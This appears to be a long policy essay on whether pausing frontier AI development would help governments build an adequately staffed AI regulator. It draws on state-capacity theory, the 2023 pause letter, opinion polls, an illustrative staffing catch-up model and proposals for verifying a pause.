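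### Capacity as an investment

Besley and Persson (2009), in *The Origins of State Capacity*, treat capacity as something a government has to build before it knows how much it will need. In the first period of their two-period model, a government inherits tax offices and courts, which limit how much it can tax and how well it can enforce contracts. It can pay to improve them, but the improvements are ready only in the second period, and it has to decide without knowing whether there will be a war then or who will be in power.

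In this model, a government invests more in state capacity if it expects a greater future need for things that benefit everyone, such as defence. It invests less if that need is already pressing, because money spent on new tax offices can't be spent on the army. It also invests more if it expects to stay in power, because otherwise its rivals could use the stronger state against its supporters.

In Britain, for example, a party that stayed in power invested in the state's ability to tax. The Whigs dominated Parliament from 1715 to 1759, and taxes rose from 16% to 20% of national income. That investment helped the government to collect 36% during the wars against Napoleon. Countries that spent more of the years from 1816 to 1975 at war later tended to collect more income tax, depend less on tariffs and have more private credit, which Besley and Persson use as a sign of legal capacity.

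Besley and Persson do not claim that war caused these differences. Some states that lost wars no longer exist and so are missing from the data, and states that were already strong may have fought more often. The correlation with war is also weaker among countries in the same region.

If the model is right, a credible warning of future danger should do more than an emergency to build lasting regulatory capacity. An emergency brings in money, but most of it is spent responding to the emergency. The US government built its wartime price control agency mostly during the war, which makes it a partial exception, but Congress let the agency lapse soon afterwards.

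A pause would have two opposite effects in this model. Governments would have fewer new systems to worry about, so they could more easily spare money and attention for a regulator. But politicians who believed the pause had removed the danger would expect less need for a regulator and invest less in one. They would be more likely to invest if they knew development would resume on a set date.

AI also divides people more than an invasion does. A translator may want the government to stop a model that a hospital wants to buy, so they may disagree about what a regulator is for. They might still agree that it should prevent a catastrophe, which is the part of AI oversight most like defence.

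### How opponents shape an agency

Legislators who create an agency usually have to bargain with people who don't want it. In a chapter of Chubb and Peterson's *Can the Government Govern?*, the political scientist Terry Moe (1989) argued that this bargaining determines how American agencies work. Wikisum's *Moe*, a set of student notes on the chapter, quotes his claim that "American public bureaucracy is not designed to be effective."

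Opponents who can't block an agency try to cripple it. They ask for procedures that let them present evidence, appeal and delay, and they demand that the agency justify its decisions with "objective" assessments. Each request sounds reasonable, and some of these requirements protect people from bad decisions.

The agency's supporters also make it clumsier. They know they will eventually lose power, so they shield the agency from politicians and write rigid rules into the statute, even where flexible ones would work better. Presidents then add their own controls.

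One of Moe's three examples is OSHA, the slow-moving workplace safety agency. Trade unions feared that a future government would neglect the agency, so they won provisions to force it to act. Business groups got responsibility split among several bodies. Some of OSHA's slowness may therefore come from a mandate that opponents helped to write, rather than from the time that regulation takes.

Moe thought the choices made when an agency is created usually last longer than later ones, which is a reason to worry about creating an AI regulator in a hurried deal over a pause. Companies that could not defeat the pause would bargain over the regulator, and the public might pay more attention to the date of the pause than to the regulator's appeals procedure.

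The theory has limits, because officials can design an agency badly even without pressure from its opponents. Moe was describing American politics, where a determined minority can often win concessions. A British government with a large majority has less need to bargain, but England's building regulator still began with a process that didn't work.

### The six months after the 2023 letter

The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its open letter on 22 March 2023, eight days after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The signatories, who included Elon Musk and the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, asked all AI laboratories to pause training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not agree quickly. They also wanted developers to work with policymakers on new AI regulators, tracking of large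 stocks of computing power, outside audits, liability for harm, and public funding for safety research.

They were therefore asking for both time and a mandate, but they didn't get the time. Google announced in May that it was training its next major model, Gemini, and in July Musk himself launched a new AI company, xAI. So the six months are a rough test of whether governments will create a mandate while development continues.

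| 2023 | What governments did | What it added to a mandate |
|---|---|---|
| 31 March | Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT for about four weeks | Nothing new; it used existing law |
| April | Britain announced its AI taskforce | Money and political backing |
| 14 June | The European Parliament agreed its position on the AI Act, with duties for the models behind chatbots | A draft of future legal powers |
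| 13 July | China issued binding rules for public generative AI services | Legal duties, enforced by existing regulators |
| 21 July | The White House announced voluntary safety commitments from seven companies | Political backing only |

No government imposed the moratorium, and by late September none had set up a new regulator with legal powers over frontier AI. Even so, Britain promised money for its taskforce less than five weeks after the letter, and President Biden issued his executive order on AI about five weeks after the six months ended.

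The record suggests that governments can begin to supply a mandate without a pause. This evidence is weak, though, because the letter calling for a pause may have helped to produce what followed. Newspapers around the world reported it, and ministers who would never have agreed to a pause may have looked for something smaller to offer. If so, demanding a pause was useful even though none happened.

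Other causes are just as plausible. ChatGPT had been public since November 2022, GPT-4 had impressed many people who ignored the letter, and the EU had been working on its law since 2021. Nobody can know whether legislators would have used the quiet months to pass laws or moved on to other subjects if the companies had stopped.

### Would one pause make the next one easier?

Many people who favour a pause want it to come later, when models are more dangerous and more useful for safety research. Some think the public will tolerate only a limited amount of pausing and don't want to waste it. During the withdrawal of Anthropic's models in June 2026, advocates of an early pause argued that this reasoning is backwards.

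Supporters of an early pause think governments can't stop an industry at exactly the right moment, so it would be reckless to try for the first time when everything depends on it. An early pause would force officials to set up chip tracking, inspections and agreements with other countries, which they could reuse. The pause might also change what people believe is possible. On this view, many people dislike AI but assume that nothing can stop it, and they would demand more of their governments after seeing one succeed.

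Their critics reply that an early pause could discredit the idea of pausing. If the existing models posed little danger, companies would ask what the pause had achieved, and nobody would have a good answer. If only one country paused, its rivals would catch up, and voters might blame the pause. After a quiet year, legislators could also decide that the problem was no longer urgent.

The critics also point to COVID-19 lockdowns, which gave both governments and opponents of restrictions practice, the former at restricting daily life and the latter at organising. A supporter of an early pause could answer that halting frontier development would disturb ordinary people far less than a lockdown did. A first attempt probably helps most if people agree afterwards that it worked, which is hard to guarantee when a policy is meant to prevent something.

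The American government's action in June 2026 is a partial test of whether a pause would supply a political mandate. The government withdrew models from use without halting the development of new ones, so it was not a pause. But it left some arrangements in place, including Anthropic's promises and the Commerce Department's right to restore its controls, and OpenAI then limited its own release without a formal order. The episode therefore made the next restriction easier to impose, as advocates of an early pause would predict.

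It did much less for the regulator, since the public record shows no new statute or budget for CAISSI resulting from the withdrawal. The security executives' protest also roughly matched the backlash that critics of an early pause expect. Eighteen days is too short a period to support strong conclusions, but officials seem to have gained more practice at stopping models than at evaluating them.

### Pausing with and without a plan for a regulator

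Whether a pause would supply a mandate depends largely on what would end it. In *Pause For Thought*, the writer Scott Alexander distinguishes a "simple pause", which lasts for a fixed period, from a "regulatory pause", which lasts until a regulator is ready. The 2023 letter proposed a simple pause. Alexander reports that the organisers of a debate later that year could not find anyone to argue for it, although many participants had signed the letter. The simple pause was a compromise between stronger positions, and they had signed to support one or another of those.

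One objection to a six-month pause was that the world would end up roughly where it started, with faster chips and perhaps with China closer behind. A simple pause also gives companies no reason to want a regulator. They can wait for it to end, and the legislature breaks no promise if it does nothing in the meantime.

David Manheim, a participant in the debate, proposed a regulatory pause instead. An agency like the FDA would fast-track small systems and test frontier models for dangerous abilities, such as hacking or copying themselves, and the pause would end once the agency was working. Companies normally gain from a regulator's delays, but during the pause every month of delay would cost them money, so they would have a reason to lobby for the agency's budget and perhaps to lend it staff.

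A pause that lasted until the regulator was ready would also give people who want a permanent halt a reason to keep the regulator unfinished. They could demand another test or a stricter standard of proof, much as the opponents of regulation Moe describes demand another appeal. Companies might also find it cheaper to campaign against the pause than to help build the agency. A legislature could reduce both problems by stating in advance what the regulator must be able to do, but someone would still have to judge whether the regulator met that standard.

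Two other contributors to the debate doubted that governments could control the length of a pause. Matthew Barnett (not the Barnett who wrote *The Closing Window*) pointed to temporary moratoria that became permanent, and to regulation that almost stopped the construction of nuclear plants for decades. Nora Belrose, who opposed a pause, expected the decision to lift it to become a partisan fight almost unconnected with the state of safety research. Such a fight would also affect regulatory capacity, because an agency at its centre would find it hard to earn credibility with both sides.

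### American opinion and the data-centre moratorium

In a survey by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right, and 8% said it was too slow (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026), the pollsters' own account, also reports that eight in ten want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control.

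*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports a smaller share in another poll, where half of the voters surveyed thought AI was moving too fast. The two polls may have asked different people different questions, so the gap doesn't show a trend. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reports that Americans want to slow AI development but not stop it, which makes it harder to cite public opinion in support of a pause.

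Public opinion on this scale has not yet produced a mandate. Few Americans think either party is better at handling AI, so neither has an obvious electoral reason to take up the cause. Even some leaders of frontier AI companies have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, but Ortutay and Sanders report that President Trump opposes one because China might gain an advantage. A little under half of the adults surveyed thought competing with China was highly important, far fewer than wanted human control of AI. The president's 67% disapproval rating on AI has not forced him to change course.

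Congress has paid more attention to the data centres that run AI. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez have introduced the AI Data Center Moratorium Act. Food & Water Watch urges support for the bill on its campaign page, *Congress*, and calls for a halt to all new data centres until "comprehensive regulations" protect people, communities and the environment.

At the start of July 2026, a data centre moratorium still had few supporters in Congress. Siegel and Portuondo (2026) reported in *Data center moratorium still has few takers on Capitol Hill* that a House committee was about to vote on a bill about data centres' energy use, and that a moratorium was not under consideration. Data centres then became a major issue in the midterm elections. On 17 November, two weeks after the elections, leading and incoming House Democrats called for a national moratorium,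 according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the same House committee, has also backed one.

Political support can evidently grow within months, but this support came more from anger about electricity bills and environmental damage than from fear of frontier AI. The bill is also far from becoming law. It would have to pass the Senate and then get either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

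A data-centre moratorium would not be a pause in the sense used here, because companies could keep training models in the data centres they already have and might build new ones abroad. Over several years, it could slow frontier development by limiting computing power. But Congress could satisfy the demand for comprehensive regulation with rules on water, noise and power prices, then end the moratorium without hiring anyone who can test a model.

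### Could the same coalition fund a regulator?

Some people think a pause is unnecessary for building capacity because any coalition able to win one could win funding for a regulator instead. This is plausible given the costs. A pause would probably cost the leading AI companies billions of dollars, so they would likely fight it, while IFP estimates that a fully equipped CAISSI would cost $84 million a year. A coalition strong enough to win a pause over the industry's opposition should find it easy to secure that funding.

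However, an order to stop and a yearly budget need different kinds of support.

| | Order to stop | Yearly budget for a regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Who can grant it | Sometimes one official, under existing law | Congress, again and again |
| What supporters must agree on | That development should stop | What the regulator should do |
| When support matters most | During a scare | After the scare has passed |
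| AI companies' likely view | Mostly opposed, unless rivals stop too | Some in favour |

A movement to stop something can include people who agree on very little else. Someone who fears human extinction, a truck driver worried about self-driving trucks and a family with a rising electricity bill could all support a halt, but they would have trouble agreeing on whom a regulator should hire first. The signatories of the 2023 letter were a much narrower group, and even they disagreed about what should follow the proposed six-month pause.

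Public anger also tends to fade before a new regulator is well established, as the wartime price controllers found in 1946. An AI regulator created during a scare would have to request funding in years when nothing alarming had happened, possibly because its work was preventing harm. Charging AI companies fees, as the FDA charges drug companies, would help, although critics would ask whether the regulator had become too eager to please the companies.

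OpenAI has asked for a better-funded CAISSI, and some Republicans who would probably vote against a pause support the centre. A campaign that demanded both a pause and more funding could lose these allies. For the next few years, a modest budget increase therefore looks easier to win if it is not tied to a pause.

The argument that a pause would supply a mandate is strongest if Congress passes the pause as a statute, because the same bill could give a regulator its powers, several years of money and a right to charge fees. Future legislators would have to pass a law to repeal these provisions, whereas a yearly budget can shrink through neglect. If a president ordered the pause under export-control law, the regulator's budget would not change.

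## If the mandate arrived, would a pause still be needed?

If a legislature gave an AI regulator a full mandate tomorrow, the regulator would still have to recruit and train people while AI companies kept releasing stronger models. Whether a pause would then help depends mostly on whether the regulator can grow faster than its workload.

### An illustrative model of catching up

The numbers in this model are invented to show how its variables interact, and are not forecasts. Let C be the number of trained staff a regulator has, and R the number it needs. Once the regulator is funded, C grows at a rate of g a year. Experienced staff have to train the recruits, which limits g. If each experienced employee can train one recruit a year, the staff can at most double every year, so g is at most 100%. AI progress makes R grow at a rate of r a year, because there are more models to test and each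 can do more.

After t years the regulator has C × (1 + g)^t staff and needs R × (1 + r)^t. It catches up when the two are equal:

t = ln(R/C) ÷ ln((1 + g)/(1 + r))

Here ln is the natural logarithm. A complete pause would stop R from growing, so r would be zero.

A hypothetical regulator has 50 trained staff and needs 400. Its staff double every year, and its requirement grows by 50% a year. Without a pause, it catches up after ln(8) ÷ ln(2/1.5), or about 7.2 years. If a pause holds the requirement at 400, it catches up in three years, because its staff have to double three times. The table changes one assumption at a time.

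| Case | Catch-up time without a pause | With a pause until it catches up |
|---|---|---|
| 50 staff, 400 needed, g = 100%, r = 50% | 7.2 years | 3 years |
| Start with 200 staff | 2.4 years | 1 year |
| Staff triple every year (g = 200%) | 3 years | 1.9 years |
| No funding (g = 0) | Never | Never |
| Requirement grows by 150% a year | Never | 3 years, then it falls behind again |

Doubling every year is fast but not absurd. UK AISI's technical team grew slightly more slowly, roughly tripling in about two years after May 2024.

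In this example, early hiring helps more than a pause. The regulator that starts with 200 staff and no pause catches up sooner than the one that starts with 50 and a pause. Tripling the staff every year without a pause works as well as doubling it with one. *Radical Optionality* takes a similar position, that governments should build capacity now and leave AI development alone, although they would still have to find the recruits.

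A pause without a mandate closes none of the gap. If the pause lasts three years but the money arrives after two, the regulator has only one year to grow before the pause ends. It reaches 100 staff and needs another 4.8 years to catch up. The pause does stop the gap from widening, though. If development had continued through three unfunded years, the requirement would have reached 1,350 staff, and a regulator funded only then would need 11.5 years to catch up instead of 7.2. Advocates of a pause can fairly count this as a benefit, provided the money eventually arrives.

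The most worrying case is the last row of the table, where r is larger than g and a single pause cannot solve the problem. A regulator that reached 400 staff during the pause would have 800 a year later but need 1,000. It would need a lasting slowdown or a way to do the work with fewer people.

Even when g is larger than r, the benefit of a pause depends on what happens when it ends. Companies could spend the pause stockpiling chips and ideas, then make up the lost progress quickly. In the extreme case, the requirement would jump from 400 to 1,350 on the day a three-year pause ended. The regulator would catch up 7.2 years after it was first funded, as if there had been no pause.

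A slowdown can deliver much of the benefit of a pause. If r fell from 50% to 25%, the regulator would catch up in 4.4 years, saving about two-thirds as much time as a complete pause would.

### Is the work growing faster?

Nobody has measured r for a real regulator, but there is some evidence that it may be rising. In autumn 2026, the independent tester METR spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic. It estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of about 1.3 to 3 times (Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

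METR's tentative view is that AI assistance causes about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimated acceleration falls to 1.4 times when METR includes models from other companies, and that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders can't check it.

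Putting METR's figure into the model would be a mistake, because models that improve twice as fast don't necessarily take twice as many people to oversee. The same team might run the same tests on each new version, and the number of companies and the variety of models matter too. But faster progress probably shortens the useful life of a test, as UK AISI found when new models beat its hardest one. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, a METR update from two weeks after the Anthropic study, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add that these capabilities are also getting harder to measure. If tests take more work to build and last for less time, testers have to do more work just to maintain the same level of testing.

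The same technology could also help the regulator. Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that AI must be speeding up Anthropic's researchers far more than twofold, because progress depends not only on their labour but also on larger training runs and on computing power for the experiments needed to find new algorithms. Cotra, who works at METR but not on this study, guesses the speed-up is about tenfold. Anthropic's staff informally report about twelvefold when they use the company's internal models.

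AI tools seem unlikely to multiply a regulator's output by ten, which would let its 50 staff do the work of 500 and end the shortage in the example. Inspectors spend much of their time on interviews, negotiations and judgement, which AI tools may speed up less than coding. Inspectors would also mostly have the public models, while the companies had better ones. A regulator that used a company's own model to inspect that company would have to trust the thing it was inspecting.

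### What else the model leaves out

The model assumes that every trained employee is equally good, but the TSA's covert test results show how misleading a headcount can be. It also omits contractors and experienced recruits, who raise C at once because they don't need training, though only until there are no more to hire.

Many tasks, such as signing a stop order or deciding an appeal, hardly depend on headcount. METR needed only a small team and about 15 interviews to produce its study of Anthropic, because the company gave it unusual access. A legal right to see internal data may sometimes help a regulator more than another hundred staff would.

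In the first example, the regulator catches up at 400 staff with a pause and at about 7,500 without one, close to the size of the whole FDA in 2000. There are probably not 7,500 people who could evaluate frontier models and would work for one government. Either growth would stall long before then, which strengthens the case for a pause, or the work does not grow in step with headcount, which weakens it. The first seems more likely for inspecting every business that uses the models, and the second for testing a handful of companies' models.

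### Two different claims about a pause

"Regulators need time" can mean that they cannot build capacity unless AI development stops, or that AI development is too dangerous to continue while they build it. The catch-up model is relevant only to the first claim. Even if a regulator needed just 2.4 years to catch up, someone who expected a catastrophe within two years would still have reason to want a pause.

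Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes a version of the second claim that does not depend on how quickly a government can hire. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he calls for companies to improve their models more slowly so that risk prevention has time to keep up. PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time* (2026) quotes his view that "even an extra year or two" could greatly reduce the risk if researchers used it to advance alignment, the work of making AI systems act as people intend.

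The most careful case for restraint is *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* by Carlsmith (2026), another Anthropic employee writing in a personal capacity. He thinks safe development depends on three abilities: making progress on safety, judging how risky the next step is, and holding back when necessary. Safety research takes time, and if companies build the next generation of AI before researchers know how to control it, humanity could permanently lose control of it. Carlsmith argues that anyone who accepts that this could realistically happen, but rejects all restraint, is in effect planning to die if it does.

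A pause would also delay the benefits of safe and very capable AI, which might cure diseases and prevent other disasters. Carlsmith assumes that about 0.75% of people die each year and that the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from other causes is about 0.1%. Even if safe superintelligence removed both dangers, another year of delay would be worthwhile if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight future generations get. Carlsmith thinks a reduction of that size is quite easy to achieve for the first few years of a pause, but not necessarily for decades.

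This argument depends on how much the risk falls in each year of delay, so it has the same weak point as the argument about capacity. A year in which researchers make no progress on safety does not reduce the risk from misaligned AI, just as a year without funding adds no inspectors. Carlsmith's numbers are also for an ideal pause that everyone obeys and that ends at the right time.

Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *We're Not Ready*, is more doubtful about how a pause would work in practice. At the time, he worked for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy and was married to Anthropic's president, which gave him a financial interest in the company. He put the chance of world-transforming AI arriving within a few years at more than 10%, and thought that adequate protection could not be ready by then. In his view, good information security alone could take years, and even decades might not be enough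 for alignment. If everyone had shared his views, there would have been a global pause. But he feared that campaigning for one would lead to a partial pause, such as rules in only some countries or a ban on large training runs that left companies free to improve their algorithms and build more chips. Progress might then be extraordinarily fast once the ban ended.

Karnofsky compared two imaginary American pauses. In one, Congress passes a moratorium on the largest training runs with broad public support. In the other, a president orders a pause that the next president will probably cancel. Karnofsky thought the first would probably be good and the second bad, though with little confidence in either view. Both pauses leave chips and algorithms unrestricted and start with weak enforcement. The main difference is that the first has enough support to last. On this view, a government could reasonably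 start a pause before it had much regulatory capacity, if it had enough political support to build that capacity afterwards.

### Who would check that companies had stopped?

Someone has to verify a pause, and the people best able to do it are the staff the regulator is supposed to train during the pause. This looks circular, but how serious the problem is depends on how many people verification takes. Verifying an order to a few companies in one country takes far fewer than verifying an international agreement.

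Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) argue in *How to pace the US frontier* that the American government could already make its companies slow down with "essentially no further preparation". They belong to the AI Futures Project, which publishes AI forecasts and wants AI development to slow. They describe four rules and suggest starting with the simplest, then moving on to harder ones, using only one of the middle two. The last column of the table is an inference from their description.

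| Rule | Example | What auditors would need to check |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Companies use all their computing power to run existing models for customers | That no training is happening |
| Minimum shares of computing power | At least 70% for customers and 25% for safety research | How each company divides its computing power, and whether it publishes the research |
| Limit on AI used for AI research | Only models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Which models the researchers use |
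| Maximum level of risk | Less than a 1% chance of existential catastrophe a month | Whether each company's risk assessment is believable |

The first three rules resemble the wartime ceilings in dollars and cents, because an auditor can check what a company does against a number. Under the second, auditors wouldn't have to decide whether a project counts as safety research. The company would have to publish the code and results, with a few exceptions, so it would gain little by disguising other work as safety research. The fourth rule requires judgement. Lifland and colleagues consider it the best in principle but say it needs more preparation and would be easier for an incompetent or malicious government to misuse.

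Compliance with a pause is harder to check than compliance with the June 2026 order that made Anthropic withdraw two models. Any customer could see that those models were gone, but training happens out of sight in data centres. Auditors would need staff who could interpret company records, and access to those records. They would have some help, because a secret training run would require many employees to stay silent, and more than 1,200 people at AI companies have signed a letter asking for the tools to slow AI development. Governments already ban some kinds of biological and chemical weapons research, and Carlsmith thinks serious enforcement of such bans usually deters most people.

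The catch-up model can roughly estimate how much enforcement would delay the regulator. Suppose that 25 of its 50 trained staff have to police the pause and can't train anyone. The other 25 need four doublings to reach 400, so catching up takes four years instead of three, still much less than the 7.2 years it would take without a pause. Policing would have to occupy 48 of the 50 before the pause slowed catching up overall. Needing staff to enforce a domestic pause therefore reduces the time it saves but doesn't defeat its purpose, at least if a few dozen people can police it. A badly policed pause would save less time than this, because secret AI training would keep R growing.

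### Inspecting a rival country

An international pause needs inspectors whom rival countries will admit, which takes more than money. Inspectors must also be able to detect the work being paused. They can find a large data centre, but a small group improving algorithms on ordinary computers is much harder to spot.

Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power would match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth would do so in about four and a half. A pause would probably slow these efficiency gains by leaving less computing power for experiments, but AI that helps with research could speed them up. Carlsmith concludes that a large group of countries could probably hold back dangerous systems for at least a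 few years by controlling chips, but that a pause of several decades would be very hard to sustain and the surveillance needed to rule out secret research would be frightening.

Letting development resume might be harder still. Within one country, a company can give a neutral agency a safety case, a detailed argument that its next model is safe, without showing it to competitors. Rival countries have no agency that both would trust. If the United States had to explain a new training method to a body with Chinese staff, its officials would assume that the method would soon reach Beijing. More inspectors wouldn't help, because each country would still distrust those who worked for the other.

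The incentives may favor a pause more than people assume. Carlsmith gives an example in which a country faces a 50% chance of human extinction if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both are patient. Racing makes sense if the rival is racing, but if the rival has stopped, it adds 40 percentage points of risk, which few governments would accept for the sake of winning. Inspectors would then mainly have to reassure two governments that both wanted to stop, which should take less intrusion than catching a determined cheat. But this works only if the leaders on both sides believe in the danger, and some may not.

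An international pause also carries risks that a domestic one mostly avoids. It could concentrate power over AI in one country or coalition, or let authoritarian states catch up, though a domestic pause could also let them catch up if they kept going. Lifland and colleagues reply that slowing American companies would also slow Chinese ones, which would have weaker models to copy and less to steal. That is plausible while the Chinese companies are behind, but less so as they approach the frontier.

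### Building the brakes first

Governments could prepare the powers, inspectors and agreements for a pause in advance, then use them if a stated warning sign appeared. Carlsmith calls this "building the brakes" and thinks the case for it is strong. Karnofsky hoped that people who disagreed about the size of the danger could at least agree on when to stop, and saw companies' responsible scaling policies as a start. In these policies, a company promises to pause if a model reaches a certain level of danger before suitable protections are in place.

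Critics of a pause can also support developing a good way to slow AI down before governments need it. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) thinks that stopping and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder, and prefers a speed that governments can adjust. But he expects governments to try to slow AI down sooner or later, and warns that they will use a flawed method if nobody has developed a good one.

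In the catch-up model, preparation raises C before any pause begins, and in the example this was more valuable than a pause. If no warning sign ever appears, the public keeps the benefits of AI and has paid only for inspectors.

The difficult part of giving governments emergency powers over AI is defining what triggers them. In one week of November 2026, politicians in California and Congress proposed such powers, none of which had become law. Bureau of AI's *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers* objects that such laws assume someone can recognise an imminent catastrophe. Officials would need to know what evidence justifies a shutdown and who may order it, and to have practised the process. The powers could also be triggered too late, because companies use their strongest models internally before the public sees them. If capabilities are improving faster and becoming harder to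 measure, officials could have little time to act on a warning.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". He instead proposes mandatory testing, outside evaluators with roughly the same access as employees, and a government power to block models that pose an unacceptable risk. To slow development, he would also require a company to wait, initially for 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable new model to improve later ones.

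Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, supports most of these proposals but wants AI research to pause as soon as possible while the United States seeks an agreement with China. He estimates that the waiting period would delay fully automated AI research by about two months and AI that can do almost all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months, with both figures in the middle of a wide range. Federal hiring is so slow that a regulator could take the whole delay to fill its first vacancies. Amodei has also committed Anthropic to try a 14-day wait, which Lifland expects to gain only a few weeks but values as practice.

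Carlsmith would prefer permanent brakes to a single pause. A company would need approval before each major step, and the standards could change with the technology. A shortage of qualified assessors would then slow companies instead of leaving new models unchecked, so the regulator's workload could not outgrow its staff for long. As in Manheim's regulatory pause, companies would have a reason to campaign for a bigger regulator or a more lenient one. This would also be a form of licensing, so it would still need a tested safety standard.
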